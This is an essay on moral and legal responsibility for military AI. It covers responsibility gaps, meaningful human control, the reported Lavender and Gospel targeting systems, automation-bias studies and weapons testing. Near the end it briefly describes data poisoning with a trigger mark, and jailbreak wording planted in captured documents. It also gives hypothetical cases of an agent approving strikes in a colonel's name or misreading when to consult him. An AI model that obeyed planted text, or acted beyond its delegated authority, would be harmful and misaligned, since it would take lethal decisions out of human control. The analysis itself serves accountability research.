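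*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, by Champagne and Tonkens, proposes that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general who volunteered would have less reason to complain of unfair treatment, which meets one of Sparrow's concerns. But volunteering gives the general no control over the weapon. It mainly provides someone who must answer questions and perhaps resign, and who may not deserve the blame.

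Others would give up the search for one blameworthy person. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022), a paper from the United States Naval Academy, argues that institutions should distribute different consequences among everyone who contributed to the outcome. The manufacturer might pay compensation and the commander might lose a promotion, while someone else faces criminal charges. To find a fair distribution, people would ask what they would accept if they did not know whether they would be the general, the company executive or the young lieutenant. Few would agree to a system in which the lieutenant takes all the blame for a weapon that other people designed and tested. An inquiry that looked only at the lieutenant would also miss earlier influences. The paper mentions that defence consultants use computer simulations that contain no civilians, and that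 these simulations indirectly influence what the armed forces buy.

Such a scheme could do a lot to close an accountability gap. It does less to address blame, because it assigns penalties according to fairness and effectiveness instead of what each person deserves. It would also need institutions willing to penalise their own leaders, and these are often missing even after strikes with ordinary weapons. One can also appeal to collective responsibility without favouring the weapons. Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, does so, but he would prohibit weapons that operate without human involvement and accept some supervised ones only under restrictive conditions.

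These replies defeat the third premise in most cases involving the weapons now in use. The main exception is a death like the farmer's, where everyone was careful.

### What is missing when nobody is to blame

The philosopher John Danaher calls one practical consequence of such deaths a "retribution gap". As Himmelreich summarises it, people want to see a wrongdoer punished, but no one is culpable. If a properly tested munition hits a wedding, for example, the state may pay the families promptly and still face demands for a trial. The army may then satisfy those demands by punishing whoever is easiest to punish, perhaps the sergeant who pressed the launch button.

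Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four problems within the "responsibility gap". A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm, as with the farmer. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain their own conduct to themselves or each other. For example, the supervisor of a ship's gun might let it fire on one aircraft but not another, and afterwards be able to say only that the display was red the first time and amber the second.

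A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation of what a public body did. This would happen if a defence ministry told parliament that software had selected the target and that the supplier's contract kept the details secret. The fourth type, an active responsibility gap, arises before any harm, when people do not recognise or act on their duty to prevent it. Engineers might assume that commanders will keep the weapon away from towns, while the commanders assume the engineers have trained it to recognise civilians.

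Sparrow's argument is mostly about culpability, which is the hardest of the four gaps to close because no reform can make a careful officer guilty. Reforms can do more to close the other three. A ministry can publish test results and write contracts that allow disclosure, and an army can state in writing who must check that a weapon is suitable for use in towns.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

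Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. They model groups of people and AI agents that produce outcomes together, and ask whether any framework can assign responsibility to individual members while satisfying four axioms:

- Attributability: members bear responsibility only for outcomes to which they causally contributed.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's responsibility cannot exceed that member's ability to predict the outcome.
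- Non-vacuity: for every type of outcome, at least one member bears more than trivial responsibility.
- Completeness: the members' shares together account for all the responsibility for every type of outcome.

Under the theorem, no such framework exists once the AI agents are autonomous enough and at least one feedback loop runs through both people and machines. The foreseeability bound makes completeness harder to meet, because an officer who could predict very little of what happened must have a small share, which makes it harder for the shares to add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that more oversight or auditing cannot solve this while the agents remain as autonomous as before.

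The relevant measure of autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is roughly the proportion of the information in the agent's beliefs that is not shared with the supervisor's beliefs. The threshold is 1 − 1/|C_min|, where C_min appears to be the smallest feedback loop that joins people and machines. For a loop of one officer and one agent, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with executive autonomy 0.8 and epistemic autonomy 0.7 would score 0.56 and exceed it. Simulations of 3,000 artificial groups agreed with the theorem, but they check the mathematics and are not evidence about real organisations.

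Whether the theorem applies to an army depends partly on whether there is a feedback loop. Once the colonel has launched a munition that is out of radio contact, nothing it does can change the colonel's orders during the attack, so there is no loop and the theorem does not cover this standard example of a responsibility gap. Targeting software like Maven does create loops, because analysts read its output and ask it for more. But if they properly examine each strike before approving it, executive autonomy should be low. The theorem's conditions are most likely to hold for an AI agent that directs drones and exchanges messages with a commander while acting on sensor data the commander never sees. Even then, the model treats the pattern of communication as fixed during the period it analyses, whereas jamming could change it from one minute to the next.

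The axioms also fit military justice poorly. A criminal court can find a colonel and a pilot both fully guilty of the same killing, or acquit them both, so it does not divide a fixed quantity of guilt. Military practice also holds people responsible for more than they can foresee. Himmelreich cites a United States Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, though this kind of responsibility does not make them criminals.

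An army can therefore avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of the axioms. If it gives up completeness, it accepts that nobody is fully responsible for some deaths. If it gives up the foreseeability bound, it may punish officers for things they could not have predicted. Sparrow described much the same dilemma in 2007, concluding that these weapons would be unfair either to potential victims or to the officer who takes the blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that their result holds only within their model. Above the threshold, they recommend shared accountability, such as the legal rule that lets courts hold several defendants collectively liable for one harm.

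### Whether generative AI widens the gap

An LLM is harder to predict than an image classifier, so on Matthias's account it should widen the responsibility gap. But his strongest case was a machine that keeps learning while it works. Most LLMs do not change until a new version is released, although their output depends on the text and data they have just received.

The standard that Simpson and Müller propose, which requires a weapon to endanger civilians less than human soldiers would, supports the opposite conclusion. Boulanin found in 2025 that robust reliability tests were missing. Without them, officials who put a generative model in control of a weapon cannot know whether it meets the standard, and the civilians who bear the risk have no say. Officials who understand this and deploy the weapon anyway are reckless in the ordinary sense. Greater unpredictability then makes the decision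 to deploy more clearly culpable, and most of the blame falls on the people who approved the system. A lieutenant who received it with a certificate of safety has a much better excuse. Better testing would weaken the charge of recklessness, and the remaining accidents would again resemble the farmer's death.

AI agents also come a little closer to the autonomy Sparrow had in mind. Simpson and Müller conjecture that people lose the control needed for responsibility when a system can choose its own ends. By that test, a commander whose agent attacks a bridge to trap enemy artillery is still responsible, because the attack was a means to an end the commander set. The test is harder to apply to an order such as "secure the valley", which leaves the agent to work out what the end is.

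Sparrow thought that a version of the argument also applies to systems that advise a human, as most documented military uses of generative AI do. He described a fighter pilot who relies on a display that labels other aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether the pilot is responsible if the label is wrong. An LLM can supply a page of reasons instead of a label. A colonel who reads that a warehouse holds artillery shells has complete control over the strike but may not know whether the claim is true. Blame then depends on whether it was reasonable to rely on the page, as it would if a human analyst had written it.

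Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders, under pressure to act faster than their adversaries, will use such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. This would not strictly be a responsibility gap, because a commander who had time to check and chose not to is still to blame, even if a court never hears the case.

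Generative AI may add a new problem when it acts in a person's name. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a "proxy gap" that arises when a partly autonomous generative agent represents a user. The user does not fully understand how the agent produces its output and has limited influence over the result. The paper is about software in general and calls its work on this gap an initial exploration.

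In a military version, an agent might answer routine messages for a colonel. A drone unit asks for permission to strike, and the agent, which has learned from the colonel's past replies, writes back "approved". The unit believes the colonel made the decision, and the colonel believes the agent handles only routine matters. If the colonel knew that the agent could answer such requests, this is ordinary delegation and the colonel is responsible. If the colonel had good reason to think it could not, the responsibility may lie with whoever configured the agent, or possibly with nobody. The operators who fired would also have a good excuse, because they had what looked like an order from their commander.

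Mao and colleagues hold that at least one person must keep decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcome. Under this rule, the colonel's agent could still report fuel and ammunition levels by itself. But it would have to send the colonel every request to fire, with the intelligence behind it, and the colonel would need enough time to read that intelligence.

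## Human approval and how much control it gives

Sending every request to fire to the colonel achieves little if the colonel can only agree. In the warehouse strike, the colonel had time to weigh a single target. A colonel who finds forty targets on a screen and presses "approve" forty times has the same formal authority, and an inquiry would find the colonel's name on each order, but it is much less clear that this colonel controlled any of the strikes.

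### Tracking and tracing

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Governments with quite different aims can support it because it leaves open how much control is meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to give the phrase a definite meaning.

"Guidance control" is an idea from the philosophy of free will. Roughly, people have it over an action if the action comes from their own way of making decisions and they would have acted differently given a good enough reason. A driver who would brake for a child has guidance control over the car, even if no child appears.

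Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for autonomous systems. The first, "tracking", requires that the system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy artillery lorries without hurting civilians. A munition that dives on anything lorry-shaped responds only to shape, but the commander would spare a bus because of the people inside it. The munition may meet the condition in an empty desert, where this makes no difference, but probably does not meet it over a town.

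"Tracing" requires at least one designer or user of the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it. An officer would qualify if they had trained with the munition, knew that it confuses buses with lorries in heavy rain and expected to answer for the result. If the same officer had received it last week with a two-page manual, somebody else would have to meet the requirement, perhaps an engineer or the general who approved the purchase.

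On this account, meaningful control does not require a human to approve each attack, and approval is not enough to establish it. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea could meet both conditions without human approval for each shot. A drone could fail both even if its operator approves every strike.

The conditions are hard to apply, however, because they do not specify how much understanding is enough. Tracing also allows the person who understands the system to be a distant designer who cannot stop a particular strike. A government could therefore claim meaningful control over a weapon that nobody in the field understands.

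An LLM could in principle make tracking easier, because a commander could tell it in ordinary language to spare ambulances and lorries carrying families. That instruction cannot be encoded as a stored shape. This helps only if the model reliably follows the instruction. Tracing also becomes harder, because few officers could predict how the model will interpret "lorries carrying families" when the camera shows a lorry covered by a tarpaulin.

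### How approval becomes empty

Time is the most obvious limit. An officer with ten seconds may have time to notice that the picture shows a school bus, but not to find out when it was taken. Extra time doesn't help much if the officer sees only a score and a map reference. To disagree with a score of 87, the officer would need the intercepts or footage behind it and some idea of what the software tends to get wrong.

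Officers also need to be free to refuse a recommendation. Assaad and Dorsey want safeguards that preserve the authority to question or override one, especially when time is short. But formal authority can have little effect in practice. If a unit requires a written explanation for each rejected target but none for an approved one, a tired lieutenant will probably approve doubtful targets. The same may happen if superiors compare units by the number of targets they process.

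Default settings can have a similar effect. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings helped the error go uncorrected. Blaming only the crew would overlook whoever established the practice.

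In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) call oversight that exists mainly on paper "an illusion of human control." They also argue that requiring human oversight where a person can't do much may divert attention from measures that would work better, such as technical safeguards or bans on certain weapons. This is a serious objection to the promise that a human will always make the final decision. But it applies to approval without real control, and an army can also respond by giving its reviewers more time and information.

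### Lavender and Gospel

The best-known allegations that human approval was a formality concern Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine, Lavender marks people and Gospel marks buildings. In April 2024 the magazine and its sister publication Local Call published a report on Lavender based on what unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told them.

Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, summarises officers' claims about Lavender, an AI system Israel reportedly used to identify targets. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they matched known militants, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 potential targets. They also said the military knew the system was only 90% accurate, but did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. One source described spending about "20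 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). Meyer notes that his magazine, Fortune, could not verify any of these claims.

The Israeli military (IDF) denied this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The reported practice was to accept as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, but the IDF said that it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

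The IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the directives. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The claim that Lavender is simply a database is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a presentation from February 2023 in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or based on the same technology.

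The technique in the presentation is "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give an algorithm surveillance data on people whom the military already suspects, together with unlabelled data on many others. The algorithm finds characteristics common among the suspects and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Officers then set the score above which a person becomes a potential target. Human Rights Watch says Gospel probably works similarly, but less is known about it. Neither system is known to be generative AI.

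Nobody outside the military knows which characteristics raise a person's score. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200 describes a "target machine" very similar to Lavender and suggests some, such as sharing a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. People who flee a bombardment also change address, and many lose their phones. If Lavender used such signs, fleeing could have raised a person's score. The system would then have failed the tracking condition, and a twenty-second review would not have corrected the failure.

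The reported accuracy of 90% is also ambiguous. It could mean that the software classifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians correctly. In a population of 2 million that includes 30,000 fighters, such software would mark 27,000 fighters and 197,000 civilians. The reported list had only 37,000 names, so the officers more likely meant that about one person in ten on the list did not belong there. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have removed some of the women but left every wrongly marked man.

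At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, or under six weeks with 20 people on duty at all times. The list would have changed in that time, and some targets would have moved. But if the officers' accounts are right, the comparison suggests that the reviews were short largely because of policy.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that the claim that reviewing each target took only seconds is likely incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The Jerusalem Post, drawing on the same investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". This is evidence that a procedure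 existed, but it doesn't show how long the analysts took.

There was also pressure to work quickly. NZ Herald, also carrying the Post's findings, reports that Gospel could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets, which let the military refill its target bank and continue its campaign without a pause. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reports one safeguard, the IDF's stated goal of a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. As described, this would be a demanding check if the analyst worked without seeing Gospel's answer, but a match would prove much less if the analyst saw that answer first.

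*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published later by RUSI, concludes that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The officers' statements are testimony about work they say they did, and their units may not have been typical.

For accountability, the threshold may matter more than the disputed number of seconds spent on each review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold of 90 yields 5,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and a threshold of 70 yields 30,000 names, 15% of them wrong. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 would then raise the number of wrong names from 250 to 4,500 before any review. Whoever lowered the threshold, and whoever decided how long a review should take, may have had more control over the deaths than the officer who approved a given strike. So even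 if the IDF's critics are right, there are people to question. Experts whom +972 Magazine consulted also attributed the killing in Gaza to human decisions.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, "algorithm aversion", is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

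Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice in a military task. Their study appeared in 2024, but they ran the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

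People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject. The differences are modest, though, and few participants were near the top of the scale, with only 25 answering both questions about AI correctly. Changing one's answer is also an imperfect measure of bias, because some of the advice was right.

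Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets might be expected to do worse because armies value speed and officers may trust machines that are supposed to be more accurate than the officers themselves. But the cadets had more training in AI and in military decisions.

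In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was correct, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

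This result is encouraging but doesn't prove that training works. The two surveys were three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for this difference. Nobody was in danger, and the study did not test experienced officers under fatigue.

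Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice. The 45% figure is uncertain, since it may include people who kept their answer because the advice agreed with it. The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519).

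Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. This is sensible when the description is true, but in the experiment it was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An army that certifies a system too generously could therefore lead its officers to check the system's advice less carefully, even if the interface stayed the same.

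Accuracy itself can have this effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People who have seen a machine be right two hundred times in a row have little reason to check the next case carefully.

The adviser in these experiments was scripted and recommended an identification. An LLM's advice comes with a page of reasons, which may help a reviewer catch errors or may make the reviewer less careful. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

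The content of an LLM's explanation probably matters more than its fluency. If the page states that lorries delivered crates to the warehouse on 4 May and links to the footage, the colonel can watch it and see that the crates contain tinned food. Without the link, the sentence only makes the conclusion sound better supported. Scharf and Bazzy also see a risk in people's tendency to treat AI systems as human, which encourages trust. People may trust software because it writes like a competent staff officer, even if it has not earned that trust.

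### What better software does to the number of mistakes

Simple arithmetic shows how accuracy and checking interact. Let N be the number of targets the software proposes, e the share of them that are wrong, and c the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. If the unit strikes every target that its reviewers approve, then

wrongful strikes = N × e × (1 − c)

All the numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

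| Case | N | e | c | Wrong targets proposed | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 80% | 20 | 4 |
| Better software, same checking | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Better software, weaker checking | 1,000 | 1% | 30% | 10 | 7 |
| Better software, same checking, more targets | 5,000 | 1% | 80% | 50 | 10 |

Halving the software's error rate cuts wrongful strikes from 4 to 2 if reviewers stay as alert as before. If they relax and catch only 30% of the errors, wrongful strikes rise to 7. Reviewers must catch at least 60% of the improved software's errors to keep wrongful strikes from exceeding the original 4.

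When the software improves, reviewers can catch a smaller share of its mistakes (a lower c) even if they work just as hard. Improvements often remove the obvious mistakes first, such as a haystack marked as a rocket launcher. The remaining mistakes may be the ones that also look convincing to a person, such as a civilian lorry painted army green. A prosecutor would then be wrong to treat a fall in c as a sign of laziness.

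The last case in the table shows the effect of increasing the number of targets, as faster software usually does. With five times as many targets, the number of wrongful strikes more than doubles, even though the software is better and the checking is equally good. The checking is also unlikely to stay as good. With 20 people on duty at every hour of one day, there are 480 hours of working time, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets and less than six minutes for each of 5,000. Having two people check each target separately would halve the time each person could spend on it.

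Twenty-nine minutes is much longer than twenty seconds, but in that time the reviewers have to read the file, find the original footage, ask about civilians and perhaps telephone someone. An LLM that summarises the file could free some time for checking. But it could also make each target's file longer, so that the reviewers spend all 29 minutes reading and never get to the footage.

The formula counts strikes instead of people killed, and it ignores correct targets that reviewers wrongly reject. It also treats a strike as rightful whenever the target was correct, although a strike on a real weapons store can still be disproportionate. But an army could measure c fairly easily by inserting known mistakes into the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. That number would give an inquiry better evidence of human control than a signature does.

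### Tools that help people refuse

Software can also give a reviewer better reasons to reject an attack. More trust in the software would have saved the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, which the American warship USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

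In the warehouse strike, a program could have compared the colonel's footage with newer images and reported that lorries had removed crates six days earlier and that people had since carried mattresses inside. An LLM could search thousands of reports for anything that contradicts the case for the strike and give the colonel the three most troubling passages, each with its source. This would improve the information on which approval depends and leave a record of what the colonel had seen before ordering the strike. Assaad and Dorsey accept that AI, if properly constrained, could improve humanitarian outcomes, though they argue that its use in Gaza has had the opposite effect.

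The IDF disputes that. In a statement to the Washington Post, which Ynetnews quotes, it said its tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate by compiling information more effectively. That reason is plausible, but the statement includes no figures that would let anyone check the result.

Software that warns commanders about civilians can be useful, but it can also fail. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israeli software estimated how many civilians were in an area by combining image recognition in drone footage with signals from smartphones to cell towers. A high count gives a commander a strong reason to wait, but a low count is much weaker evidence that an area is clear, because people may be indoors with dead phones. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel had cut Gaza's power lines and the bombing had damaged the telephone network, so commanders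 could wrongly conclude that few civilians were present. The officers who spoke to +972 said some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a targeted building.

An army could reduce this danger by using the count only to stop strikes, never to justify them, so the colonel would still need someone to watch the doors. Even under this rule, a good warning tool may encourage errors of omission, which the West Point experiment was not designed to measure. If the software has flagged every occupied building for months, a colonel who sees no warning may order the strike without asking who is inside.

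## Whether anyone can predict what the system will do

A colonel can reasonably treat the absence of a warning as a sign that a building is empty only if someone has measured how often the warning tool misses occupied buildings. A weapon that selects its own targets also needs a measured error rate before anyone can reasonably rely on it. A colonel who could not have known that a munition confuses buses with lorries is hard to blame when it hits a bus. Sparrow excused the programmers of weapons that learn partly because programmers cannot foresee what such weapons will do.

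A lawful attack also requires foresight, because a commander who has no idea what harm to expect cannot judge whether the attack is proportionate. The proportionality rule comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which also prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its effects may therefore be acting unlawfully before anything goes wrong. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the CCW have affirmed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

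An artillery officer knows how widely shells scatter around the aim point, but not where the next one will land. The colonel doesn't have to predict each impact either, but needs to know how often the munition dives on something other than an artillery lorry over a district like this one.

### From legal review to field trials

Before a weapon enters service, states are supposed to find out whether anyone can predict what it will do. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) calls this one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war. The United States has not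 ratified the protocol, but its armed forces review new weapons as a matter of policy. Each state chooses its own procedure, and none has to publish the result.

A review of the loitering munition would go roughly like this:

1. The lawyers decide whether it is a weapon, means or method of warfare at all.
2. They check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
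3. They ask whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.
4. They read the plans for its use and the test results, because a munition that is acceptable over open desert may not be acceptable over a town.
5. They approve it, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as a minimum distance from built-up areas.
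6. If the developers later change it substantially, the lawyers review it again.

A drone with a warhead is clearly a weapon, but it is much harder to decide whether software that ranks targets is one. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, an article from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, examines earlier reviews of cyber weapons for criteria. It also discusses when a tool that keeps learning should trigger a new review. Governments are still comparing review methods. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting on such reviews, which the Australian government convened in Geneva.

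The lawyers depend on engineers for evidence from what armed forces call testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the product meets its written specification, and validation checks whether a product that meets it can do the job.

The developers might start by specifying that the munition may attack at most one in every 10,000 civilian vehicles it passes. They run the classifier on labelled footage withheld from its training, and then simulate whole flights. Next they fly real munitions without explosives over a range where buses, tractors and lorries are driving. Ordinary crews then use the weapon in an exercise, since soldiers make mistakes that engineers don't. Once the weapon is in service, the army should keep recording failures and reporting them to the developers.

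Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it. It says the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground. If so, some legal reviews must be taking place without the test results they depend on, and civilians are exposed to failures that testing on a range might have found.

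### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the munition passes every trial. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three" to work out what this proves. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

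(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 13,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |
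| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 |

The last column uses the number of targets that, according to the Pentagon, Maven helped American forces strike in 38 days. It is there to show scale, not to estimate Maven's errors. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But 300 test flights without a failure, which would be expensive for a real munition, cannot rule out 130 failures in a campaign of that size. A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000.

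The rule requires independent trials, so each frame of recorded footage can't count as one of the 30,000. A classifier that recognises a bus in one frame will almost certainly recognise it in the next. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but 30,000 frames from ten flights may be worth little more than ten trials.

### When the battlefield differs from the test

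The rule of three also holds only if the trials resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites, Maven's computer vision correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are at least two years old and may not describe the current software. They also cover only recognition, before any analyst has checked the result.

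A system's overall accuracy in a test depends on the mix of conditions in that test. If a system were right 70% of the time in clear weather and 30% of the time in fog, a test set with one foggy image in four would give an average of 60%. A unit fighting in fog for a month would get 30% accuracy, and its commander could not have predicted this from the average.

The software's own confidence score may not help either. In 2021 Daniel Simpson, then a major general in the US Air Force, said that an experimental targeting system had been about 25% accurate in real conditions but had reported a confidence of 90%. He blamed the training data.

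Unlike fog, enemies can cause mistakes deliberately. An enemy who discovers that a tarpaulin and some branches hide a lorry from the classifier will put them on every lorry, so a failure that occurred once in 10,000 trials could become normal within a week. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

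Failing to recognize a target mainly harms the attacker. Civilians are in more danger if the enemy starts moving guns in buses, because the developers may respond by retraining the classifier to label some buses as targets.

Testers can deal with part of the problem by testing each set of conditions separately, but ten combinations of weather, light and terrain would take 300,000 trials without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 for each. Restricting where soldiers may use the weapon is usually easier. Few unexpected situations arise for a ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming missiles over open sea, so its crew can foresee its effects much better than the colonel can foresee those of a munition circling over a town.

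### What a language model adds

All of these difficulties arise with ordinary image classifiers. An LLM makes several of them worse and adds some of its own.

Classifiers are also given images that nobody listed in advance, but with an LLM it is unclear even which 30,000 requests would represent real use. Grading is also harder because someone has to decide whether each answer is right. A computer can put 30,000 questions to a model overnight, but at five minutes per answer, grading them would take a military lawyer 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The grader also has to look for invented facts because, as Boulanin notes, generative models frequently "hallucinate", producing false statements or descriptions.

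Variation between runs, which comes mainly from sampling, is mostly new. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, measured how often a model's advice changes. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

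In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Models gave the same recommendation in all five runs for only 43% of these prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

Part of this variation comes from the experiment's settings. The experimenters left sampling on and shuffled the order of the options each time, although the order had little effect on the escalation answers. An army could switch sampling off, but more consistent answers are not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

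Retraining can also change a classifier after approval. But suppliers replace commercial LLMs often, and the results of 30,000 clean trials strictly apply only to the version that passed them. If a supplier replaced its model every three months, testers would have to run more than 300 trials a day to finish before the next replacement. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, points out that updates after approval undermine Article 36's premise that a state can assess a weapon before deploying it.

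Data poisoning is another problem that LLMs share with older machine learning. An attacker who slips altered pictures into a training set might teach a classifier that any vehicle with a certain painted mark is a bus. Ordinary trials would not reveal this, because none of the test vehicles would have the mark. LLMs are more exposed because developers train them largely on text from the internet.

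Boulanin also mentions jailbreaking, in which someone words an input so that the model ignores its restrictions. An enemy may be able to do this without access to the training data, by planting such wording in documents that a model reads after they are captured.

Misread instructions are mostly a problem of generative AI, since an image classifier takes no instructions in ordinary language. They matter most for AI agents, which may have to decide when to consult a person. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents still have to make this decision when designers write explicit rules for seeking human input, because an LLM has to interpret the rules. Suppose the colonel's rule is "ask me if civilians may be present", and the camera shows washing on a line behind the gun position. The agent will ask the colonel only if it interprets "may" broadly enough to cover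 this case.

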